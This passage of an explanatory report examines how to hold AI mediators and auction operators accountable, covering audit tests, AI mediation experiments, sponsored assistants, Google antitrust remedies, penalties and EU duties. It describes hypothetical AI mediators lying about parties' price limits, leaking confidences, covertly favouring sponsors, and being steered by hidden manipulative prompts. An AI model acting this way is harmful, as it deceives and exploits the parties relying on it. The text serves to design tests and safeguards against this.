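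| Operator's reward | False message that pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the seller's gain | To the buyer: the seller will not go below $70 | $75 instead of $60 |
| 10% of the buyer's gain | To the seller: the buyer can't go above $50 | $45 instead of $60 |
| $5 per settlement | To the seller: such cameras now sell for $45 | A deal at $48 instead of none |

In talks without a price rule, a mediator paid per settlement can also lie to both sides. For example, it tells the buyer that the seller won't go below $60 and the seller that the buyer won't go above $60. They settle at $60, which is also the midpoint of their real limits, so the price alone doesn't expose either lie.

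By Kydd's argument, the buyer should ignore such a mediator when it urges him to offer more. He can believe the same advice from a mediator that earns a share of his savings, because it would gain if he offered less. But the seller should then ignore that mediator when it urges a lower price.

### Five tests

An AI mediator is easier to test than a human one because the tester can give it the same case hundreds of times and start it each time with no memory of the earlier runs. The first three tests below use invented cases, and the last two check real negotiations.

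1. Swap the parties' roles. Let a company called Alder sell the camera and one called Birch buy it, then let Birch sell and Alder buy, with the same limits and the same wording. If the mediator favours sellers, the price will average more than $60 both times. If it favours Alder, the price will be high when Alder sells and low when Alder buys. The tester should also reverse the order in which the mediator hears from the two sides. This test misses favouritism that depends on something the tester didn't swap, such as how long a customer has had an account.

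2. Vary who pays. The tester runs the same case with the seller paying the fee, then the buyer, then both, and checks whether the price moves. To test the effect of payment per settlement, the tester adds cases where the limits don't overlap and counts how often the mediator produces a deal anyway. Someone with access to the mediator's instructions has to help, because an outsider can't change what the operator tells the model about its fees.

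3. Plant a harmless secret. The seller confides an invented detail with no bearing on the price, for example that he keeps the camera in a green biscuit tin. If the buyer hears about the tin, the mediator is repeating confidences. If it appears in a later negotiation, the mediator is also keeping them. A mediator might guard odd details but make use of valuable ones, so in a random half of cases the seller should also confide that he needs the money by Friday. If the price is lower in those cases, the mediator has used the secret against him.

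4. Compare notes afterwards. The seller says he told the mediator $40, and the buyer shows the message that says $70. In an auction, the operator could blame a missing bidder for the difference, but here there are only two parties, so one comparison is enough. A mediator can protect itself by being vague, for instance by saying that it doubts the seller will go much lower. Parties who expect to deal with each other again may prefer to show their messages to an auditor, so that neither learns the other's limit.

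5. Seal the limits beforehand and open them later. Each party puts its limit in a digital sealed envelope, a cryptographic commitment, and gives the other party a copy. It also opens the envelope privately for the mediator, which can then check that it received the same figure. When the parties open their envelopes after the deal, anyone can see that the midpoint was $60. The seller can't change his figure afterwards to accuse or protect the mediator. The test doesn't show whether $40 was really the least he would accept, and it only works for promises about numbers.

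For the role swap, the number of pairs of cases needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × s²/d²,

where d is the price difference within a pair that the tester wants to detect, and s is how much that difference varies by chance (its standard deviation). As with the coin-flip test, this allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the mediator's prices vary by chance with a standard deviation of $8, so that s is about $11.30. If the mediator shifts each price by $2 in Alder's favour, the two prices in a pair differ by $4 on average, and 63 pairs are enough. A shift of $1 takes 251 pairs. The planted secret needs about as many runs as the easier of these cases. If a mediator leaks it in one negotiation out of 20, then 59 negotiations give a 95% chance of catching at least one leak.

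### Experiments with AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team presented in 2024. It helps groups with different political opinions find a statement they can support. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one model drafts statements from the members' opinions and another predicts how much members will like them. The members criticise the result, and the system revises it. The team tested it with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

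*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the discussions left groups less divided. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but its revised statements gave minority views too much weight. The researchers could measure this because they had everyone's opinions, but a participant who knew only his own could not.

A system that looks for the statement most people will endorse has much the same goal as a mediator that earns a fee per settlement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In a dispute over money, the more practical worry is that the parties may accept a proposal because it is vague or because one side misunderstands it.

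In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute about a basketball shirt. An AI model played the buyer, who wanted a refund. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
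| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. The AI did calm sellers, though. Their negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after its messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's judgements of anger but not at all with their judgements of fear. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most. The human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties settled, which gave them a good reason to distort the truth, but the study didn't measure whether mediators' statements were accurate.

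In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) used a safer arrangement. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web address on their own. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested this procedure in 1985.

Both sides accepted 65 of the 75 proposals. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, but every proposal added other terms, such as when to pay and who handles the transfer, which most of the original deals had left out. Participants rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a group without the AI. Yang and Nyarko caution that the attention people received in the interview may explain part of this difference, and that they measured opinions, not the value of the new terms.

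This order protects the parties in two ways. If the camera's buyer and seller have already agreed on $60, a false claim that the seller won't go below $70 does no damage, because the buyer can keep the first deal. They may also have less reason to hide information. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best. Only 42% recommended it when asked before an auction, but 94% of the winners did so once the price was fixed. But a secret revealed after one deal can still hurt a party in the next, so the mediator's confidentiality still matters.

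### Bargaining agents and sponsored assistants

Parties may also send AI agents to bargain for them, and a mediator can exploit the agents' habits without saying anything false. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that agents in Microsoft's simulated market preferred the first offer they received. In one setting, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, and in some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. A mediator could therefore favor one side by delivering that side's offer early. A role-swap test catches this if the tester records the time of each message as well as its content.

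A party's satisfaction is weak evidence that the mediator was fair, since the employees who got worse deals in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't notice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well people notice when an assistant serves someone else. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

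| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored one | Share of suspected books that were really sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI assistant showing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warnings and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

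The last column counts people who suspected nothing as zero. The labels made no significant difference to what people chose, which suggests that telling the buyer "the seller pays this mediator" would not be enough to protect him. The result doesn't prove that the sponsored books were bad choices, since people were about as willing to keep them when offered a dollar instead.

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this in simulated shopping, without human participants. A mediator could do the same by asking the seller, but never the buyer, whether he is short of time. A tester who swaps roles should therefore compare the questions each side receives, as well as the final price.

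Shoppers can counter an AI model's preference for sponsored products with a simple request for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens removed this preference in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A party to a negotiation can also ask the mediator for a table of both sides' gains, but he can't check the other side's column. The method Wu and colleagues used to test AI models' flight recommendations carries over better. They drew the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so that a model's preference for one airline couldn't be mistaken for an effect of commission. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model and customer type, enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between two groups.

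### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

An arbitrator decides a dispute instead of recommending a settlement. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. AAA-ICDR (2025) promised human oversight when it announced the system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first AI tool from a major arbitration institution to generate awards, and reports that its makers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Parties have to opt in. According to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the system identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award for review. *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) noted that it still handled only this type of dispute in February 2026.

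The trick with the camera is harder to pull off in documents-only cases, because the parties in an arbitration normally see each other's submissions. But a system trained on past awards may copy the biases of past arbitrators. If it awarded contractors 4% too much, the bias would show only across many cases, because in a single case an award of $52,000 looks as reasonable to a human reviewer as one of $50,000.

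A simple role swap doesn't work well here. The tester can swap the companies' names, but a contractor and a property owner have different duties, so swapping their roles creates a different dispute. A better test of contractor bias is to give the AI old cases that it didn't see in training and compare its answers with the independent decisions of several experienced arbitrators. The parties should ask for the results before they opt in.

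### Doing without a trusted mediator

The parties may not need a mediator whose only task is to apply a formula. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) proves that a large enough group can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. If the messages follow a common clock, n participants can do this despite cheating groups of up to k members when n > 3k. Guarding against a single cheat therefore takes at least four participants, so the result doesn't help two people who want to negotiate alone.

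Two people can use other cryptographic protocols, which rely on problems too hard for computers to solve in practice. These can calculate the midpoint of $40 and $80 without showing either figure to anyone else. But the seller knows his own limit is $40, so he can work out from a price of $60 that the buyer would have paid $80. An honest mediator that used the midpoint rule would reveal the same information.

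The parties can reveal less by fixing a price in advance and trading only if both accept it. At $50, the camera sells, and each side learns only that the other agreed. Neither gains by lying, because its answer can't change the price. But they miss some good deals, such as one between a seller who would accept $55 or more and a buyer who would pay up to $80.

Other negotiations need a mediator that can read and understand. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to explain it before an investor can tell what it is worth, but the investor could then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a secure enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the steps:

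1. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent explains the idea, and the two agents negotiate.
2. If they reach a deal, the program releases the agreement, which binds both sides.
3. If they don't, it releases no transcript and deletes everything the agents said.

The agents may make mistakes, so *NDAI Agreements* caps what the investor's agent can spend and sets a minimum that the inventor's agent can accept. The arrangement also depends on the enclave staying secure, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break it.

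*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, generalises the idea. It proposes that a capable model act as the trusted third party when a task is too complicated for cryptography. The model keeps no memory between cases, and strict rules limit its inputs and outputs. A mediator might, for example, be limited to answering with a whole-dollar price from $0 to $100 or the words "no deal". With only 102 possible answers, the mediator can't repeat one side's business plan to the other.

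The mediator can still answer $75 when the honest answer is $60. In the camera example, the parties can detect this because they have agreed on a formula. But suppose two founders are splitting up a company, where one supplied the money and the other did most of the work. The mediator then has to judge what each contribution deserves. If it always gives a little extra to the founder with the money, the enclave will still correctly certify that the promised model ran and retained nothing. A role swap can show whether the names or the order of the submissions affected the result, but not whether money should count for more than work. The founders have to settle that themselves, perhaps by having the mediator decide a few invented break-ups and checking that both accept the answers before they submit their own case.

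Secrecy also protects a dishonest party. One founder could hide an instruction to the model in his confidential statement, and the other would never see it. Yang and Nyarko cite research by Schneider and others in which people easily exploited AI negotiators with manipulative prompts. The enclave could run a separate check for such instructions, but the founders would have to trust that check as well.

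A mediator that deletes everything leaves no record for an auditor, and after a failed negotiation the parties can't find out whether "no deal" was an honest answer. Some testing can happen inside the enclave before the deletion. The program could judge every case twice, swapping the founders' labels, A and B, and the order of their statements the second time. If one founder gets 54% in the first run and 48% in the second, the program awards her 51%, which removes any advantage from being called A or going first. It can also publish the average gap between the two runs over a thousand cases, which reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

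## Who holds the operator to account

Receipts, coin-flip tests, replays and the published gap between a mediation program's two runs all give outsiders grounds for complaint. But a complaint achieves little unless someone can make the operator change the program or pay for the harm. In the Google cases, courts and regulators have tried or considered most of the available ways to hold an operator to account, so those cases are useful for comparing them.

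### Seven arrangements

| Arrangement | What someone has to know | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | Who owns the operator and the participants | The owner, and customers who have to move | The new owner still wants revenue, or later buys a participant |
| Published code | Whether the published code is the code that runs | Whoever maintains the code | Someone changes the bids before they reach the code |
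| Conduct rules | Whether the operator broke a listed rule | The operator, plus the court's time | The operator finds a trick that isn't on the list |
| Disclosure of rule changes | Whether the operator changed anything | The operator | Notices are vague, late or incomplete |
| Independent monitor | Almost everything the operator knows | Usually the operator | The monitor starts late or comes to depend on the operator |
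| Fines | Whether the operator broke the law | The public pays for the investigation | The fine is too small or too unlikely |
| Private damages | Whether the operator broke the law, and what each victim lost | The victims, at least until they win | Victims never notice, or can't prove the amount |

Separate ownership requires the least knowledge from outsiders. In the earlier first-price auction example, the operator gained from favouring its affiliate only because of a bonus of 0.10. If it sells the affiliate, it loses the bonus, and the same favouritism costs it 0.05. Outsiders can know this without inspecting its auctions. But the operator still has an interest in revenue after the sale, and the exchanges that set floors at 95% of the top bid didn't need an affiliate to profit from them.

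Published code lets participants read the operator's rules, but only for the step that the code describes. In Project Bernanke, Google Ads changed its advertisers' bids before sending them to the exchange, so even a perfect copy of the exchange's code would not have revealed the change.

### Google Search: disclosure and a technical committee

In September 2025, Judge Mehta decided what Google had to do about its search monopoly. The plaintiffs wanted a judgment that would last up to ten years and force Google to sell its Chrome browser. Google wanted a three-year ban on exclusive contracts and little else. Mehta set the term at six years. He refused to order the sale because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

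Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia addressed the pricing knobs by requiring Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. He said this should stop Google "from increasing prices by secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions". He turned down requests for more detailed search data and for the return of exact keyword matching, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that either would promote competition. Advertisers will therefore learn about material rule changes but won't get better data for measuring how those changes affect their own prices. Mehta also refused to ban self-preferencing because he found no legal or factual basis for a ban.

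The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered that December, requires Google to periodically report certain kinds of auction changes to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. For each change, Google must show what it told the public or explain why the public doesn't need to know. The plaintiffs may challenge a disclosure they find inadequate. Before the reporting starts, the plaintiffs must propose to the court which changes count and how often Google must report.

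Google has to report changes that result from experiments, but not the experiments themselves. If it repeated its 2017 test of higher format prices and then dropped the idea, the advertisers in the test would pay more and the committee would receive no report.

The committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as software engineering, economics and artificial intelligence. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one, and a majority of those three choose the other two. Unless the court approves, members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, and cannot work for either while serving or for a year after leaving. Members can interview Google's staff, copy documents, and study and run its source code and algorithms.

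The committee's members report in writing every three months for the first three years, but only to the plaintiffs. They may not make public statements about their work, so an advertiser has to rely on the committee without being able to read its findings.

During negotiations over the text, Google (2025) objected that the plaintiffs' draft let the committee and the plaintiffs, rather than the court, define Google's obligations. The final version lets Google contest any recommendation about what the judgment requires.

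Setting up the committee was slow. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the court appointed the first three members in January, but talks about their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection lasted until the end of March. On 4 May the report listed these open items:

- The committee had proposed its last two members, and the court had not yet appointed them.
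- Google had sent a first draft of the agreement on access to source code in mid-April, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it.
- The committee had asked Google on 2 April for advice on data security and an interview with an expert, and had received neither.
- The plaintiffs had not yet proposed which auction changes Google must report.

The plaintiffs had also rejected Google's first candidate for internal compliance officer and accepted its second. This is one side's account, and Mehta had expected the setup to take a year. But five months after the judgment, the committee still had no agreement that let it inspect the auction's code.

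In their *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides also disagreed about how much Google may see of what third parties submit to the committee. Google can hardly answer an accusation it hasn't read, but an advertiser that depends on Google may stay silent if Google will learn who complained. Mehta had also declined to ban retaliation, because he considered the proposed ban too vague.

In October 2026, Google told the court that enforcers were demanding measures beyond the remedies order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed. Google denies that it broke the law, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with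 Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google wins outright, the duty to disclose auction changes and the committee both lose their legal basis.

### Google's ad exchange: why the judge refused a sale

In the advertising technology case, the plaintiffs asked Judge Brinkema to change who owns the auction by making Google sell AdX within a year. They also wanted Google to publish DFP's "final auction logic", the code that chooses the winning ad, under an open-source licence. If competition hadn't returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP too.

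The Department of Justice argued that conduct rules would require Google to act "contrary to its economic incentives and past behavior" and would turn the judge and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats" who supervise it indefinitely. Publishing the auction code was supposed to let outsiders confirm that Google wasn't manipulating the result. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, told AdExchanger that this unfamiliar idea had made Google's job easier, because selling a company is normal, unlike a conditional, phased break-up. Grant Whitmore, an industry witness quoted in the Department of Justice's trial slides, called the open-source plan "a great start".

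Google (2025) replied that anyone seeking a forced sale bears a "heavy burden" of proof. It also argued that an open-source auction didn't match the conduct the court had found illegal, that the plaintiffs hadn't shown a need for it, and that it would harm consumers. Its lawyer Karen Dunn said Google could carry out conduct rules within 12 to 18 months.

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals. PPC Land (2026) lists the practical reasons reported that day. AdX had no obvious buyer, since a bid from Microsoft would trigger its own antitrust review. Appeals could delay a sale for years, by which time the market might have changed. The disruption might hurt small publishers that use DFP for free. Conduct rules could start working within a year.

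The full opinion became public two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) also describes two legal reasons. Brinkema agreed with Google that courts don't order divestiture in cases of illegal tying, and she held that structural remedies are not meant to provide "certainty" that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. She also thought AI might threaten the growth of display advertising on the open web.

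Montoya, who favours a break-up, finds the point about buyers unfair. She says interested companies had testified, but no company commits to a purchase this large before examining the business. She also points to evidence that whenever customers forced Google to drop one tactic, it came up with another. This is the main weakness of conduct rules, since a list of banned tactics can't include those a company hasn't yet devised.

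The argument about delay is stronger. At the closing hearing, Brinkema said that conduct rules "could go forward whether there is an appeal pending or not", according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. Yet any company that can afford years of appeals could use the same argument against a forced sale. American agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes, so an operator of that size has little reason to fear losing its auction.

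Brinkema did accept most of the conduct rules that the two sides had proposed:

- AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers.
- AdX and DFP must both work with Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding.
- Websites can again set different floors for different buyers.
- Google may not use first look or last look for display ads on the open web.
- Google Ads may not favour Google's own exchange and ad server, unless an advertiser's instructions about its return on investment call for it.

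Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026), which called the result substantial relief. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years. PPC Land reports that the plaintiffs had asked for ten years of conduct rules, while Montoya reports fifteen. The rules don't cover DV360, the buying tool in which Google allegedly ran Project Poirot. Google still owns AdX, so the monitor has to work against the same incentive Google had before.

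### A judgment full of brackets

Brinkema told the parties to draft one judgment together and to put each side's version in brackets wherever they disagreed. They filed 41 pages on 2 October. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes the disagreements. The plaintiffs want Google to open AdX to rivals within six months, and Google wants twelve. Under Google's wording, websites outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The sides also disagree about rights to data and the monitor's authority. The plaintiffs included a section on enforcement, which Google left out as unnecessary.

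Brinkema had not signed the document by 6 October, so she still had to choose between the versions. In her written opinion, she called for the search for a monitor to begin immediately and said she expected the rules to be in place within 15 months.

Both sides can appeal the outcome. The Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to break up Google's ad tech business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In October, Gannett, the Daily Mail and many other publishers told a New York judge that Google's appeal should not delay their own damages trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

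### Brussels and the damages suits

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for much of the same conduct, but it hasn't decided what Google must change. In November 2025, Google offered commitments very close to what Brinkema later ordered, and in January 2026 it asked the EU's courts to annul the decision. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, has signalled that structural remedies appear necessary. According to PPC Land, the competition lawyer Damien Geradin called Google's package "entirely useless". A year after the fine, the Commission could still order Google to sell what Brinkema let it keep.

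Rival exchanges are suing Google for damages. Index Exchange filed a claim in the Virginia court in November 2025, alleging that Project Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by up to 90% while AdX received full bids. Teads sued in New York in August 2026. It estimates that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad views between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid through all exchanges, as its competitors do.

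If the exchanges had kept 20 cents per thousand views, they would have earned roughly $1.4 billion more between them. American antitrust law triples damages, which would bring the total to about $4.1 billion. The 20 cents is an assumption, and each exchange has to prove its own share.

Proving a loss is hard because bidders would have behaved differently in an honest market. In the Bernanke example, the first website lost $4 only if advertisers would have bid the same under honest reporting. Google's lawyers will probably argue that advertisers would have bid less. Small victims may not find such a fight worthwhile. Larger ones benefit from Brinkema's finding that Google broke the law, which the government spent years and public money to obtain.

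### When a penalty deters

An operator that cares only about money will follow the rules if cheating loses money on average. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that someone catches and punishes the operator, and F the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × F > G, or F > G/p.

If cheating brings in $100 million and the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million for cheating to lose money on average. A $150 million fine would cost the operator an average of only $37.5 million, even though the fine is larger than the gain.

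| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed for a gain of $100 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200 million |
| 1 in 4 | $400 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |

Safe deviations belong near the bottom of this table because they are hard to detect. A monitor with access to the records can move them up. If it raises the chance of punishment from one in ten to one in two, a $200 million penalty deters as much as a $1 billion penalty would without the monitor. A court that doubts it could impose a huge fine should therefore put more effort into detection.

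Triple damages meet the condition when the chance of punishment is above one in three, provided the victims' losses equal the operator's gain. Delay weakens every penalty. At a return of 7% a year, money roughly doubles in ten years, so if the operator pays ten years after cheating, the $400 million penalty has to be about $800 million.

Outsiders can't say whether the Commission's fine passes this test, because they don't know how much Google gained. The fine works out to €268 million a year over about eleven years. If Google had expected an even chance of such a fine, that prospect would have deterred only conduct worth less than €134 million a year to the company, before allowing for the delay. Google also risks damages and the cost of new rules on top of the fine.

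The sum assumes that whoever makes the decision takes the penalty into account. A program trained on this week's revenue won't account for a fine imposed years later. Engineers could subtract the expected penalty from the program's reward. If a deviation earns $1 per sale and carries a one-in-four chance of a $5 penalty, the program loses 25 cents on average and learns to avoid it. But if the engineers estimate the chance at one in ten, the same deviation earns an average of 50 cents, so the program learns to deviate. It may also learn to cheat only customers who never complain, which further lowers the real chance of a penalty. Keeping forbidden information away from the program is more reliable than penalizing its misuse.

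### Who should pay the auditor

Monitors raise the chance of detection only if they report what they find. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, who may lose the next contract after an unwelcome report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. Over two years, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They made four changes:

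1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
3. Other technicians revisited some factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

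The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. The changes also suit measurements that a second person can repeat. A second auditor could likewise replay an auction, but two careful auditors could disagree about whether a ranking favours the platform.

Google pays for the technical committee in the search case, but it can't use payment as leverage as freely as a Gujarati factory could. It picks only one of the five members. Failing to pay promptly violates the judgment, and if Google disputes a bill, it has to prove the amount is unreasonable. Reappointment is a weak point, because after three years Google alone decides whether to ask the court to keep or replace the member it chose. The plaintiffs have the same power over theirs. The judgment also doesn't provide for a second team to repeat the committee's inspections, as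 the Gujarat package did.

In a smaller market, operators could pay fixed fees into a pool run by a regulator or trade body, which would assign auditors at random. A second auditor could then replay 50 out of every 1,000 auctions that the first had approved. If the first auditor had concealed problems in 10% of them, the second would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. At 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, so the regulator or trade body should combine each auditor's results over several years.

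### What an AI mediator owes the parties

The parties to a mediation usually have no regulator to protect them, so they depend on whatever duties the law or their contract puts on the operator. The EU's AI Act classes some mediation tools as high-risk. That category includes AI meant for courts to use in researching and interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to a case, and AI meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits the dispute resolution uses to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Tools that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can fall outside the category.

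An AI that drafts binding arbitration awards in Europe would normally qualify. The tool that suggests a price for a used camera wouldn't, because a buyer and seller who haggle have no dispute to resolve. An AI that proposes a settlement the parties can refuse is harder to classify.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

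| Duty | What the AI Act will require of high-risk dispute tools |
|---|---|
| Loyalty to the parties | No such duty, though providers must check their training data for bias |
| Disclosure of who pays | Nothing |
| Retained logs | Automatic logs, which the operator must normally keep for at least six months |
| A right to replay | None for the parties, though authorities can demand records |
| Liability | Fines, but no compensation for the parties |
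| Appeal to a human | Human oversight, and in some cases an explanation, but no right to a fresh decision |

Everything in the table that the Act doesn't require is only a proposal, unless a contract or another law supplies it.

A mediator can't be loyal to both sides on price, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But it can promise to follow the announced procedure, keep each side's secrets and take no hidden benefit. An AI agent that bargains for one party should owe that party full loyalty, as a human agent does.

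The EU's 2013 directive on consumer disputes bars tying the pay of the people who resolve them to the outcome. It was written for human decision-makers, but a contract can apply the same rule to software. In the camera example, a flat $5 fee, due whether or not the parties settle, makes all three lies described earlier unprofitable. Disclosure alone is weaker, as the labels in the e-book experiment suggest.

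**Logs and replay.** Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a construction dispute in which a party discovers a problem the following year. The contract should require the operator to keep the log until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and to keep the exact model too, since nobody can replay a case without it. If secrecy matters, the operator can encrypt the log and divide the key between the parties, so that the log can be opened only if both agree or a judge orders them to cooperate.

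The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A buyer who paid $75 instead of $60 would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, and few people would do that over $15.

The contract should instead set a fixed penalty large enough to deter lying. The lie about the seller's limit earned the operator an extra $1.50. If only one buyer in twenty compares notes with the seller, refunding his $15 costs the operator an average of 75 cents per lie, so lying still pays. The penalty has to be more than $30, which is $1.50 divided by 0.05. A payment of $50 for every proven false statement would be enough, and the buyer wouldn't need to show how much he had lost.

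**Appeal to a human.** EU data protection law lets individuals ask for human intervention in some decisions made entirely by software, but it doesn't protect companies. A human who reviews an AI's draft award, as at the American Arbitration Association, may approve it too easily, so on appeal a different person should decide from the documents before reading the AI's draft. In a mediation, either side can refuse a deal, so an appeal is most useful after they have made one. A buyer who learns that the seller would have accepted $40 needs someone who can confirm from the log what the mediator told him and cancel the sale.
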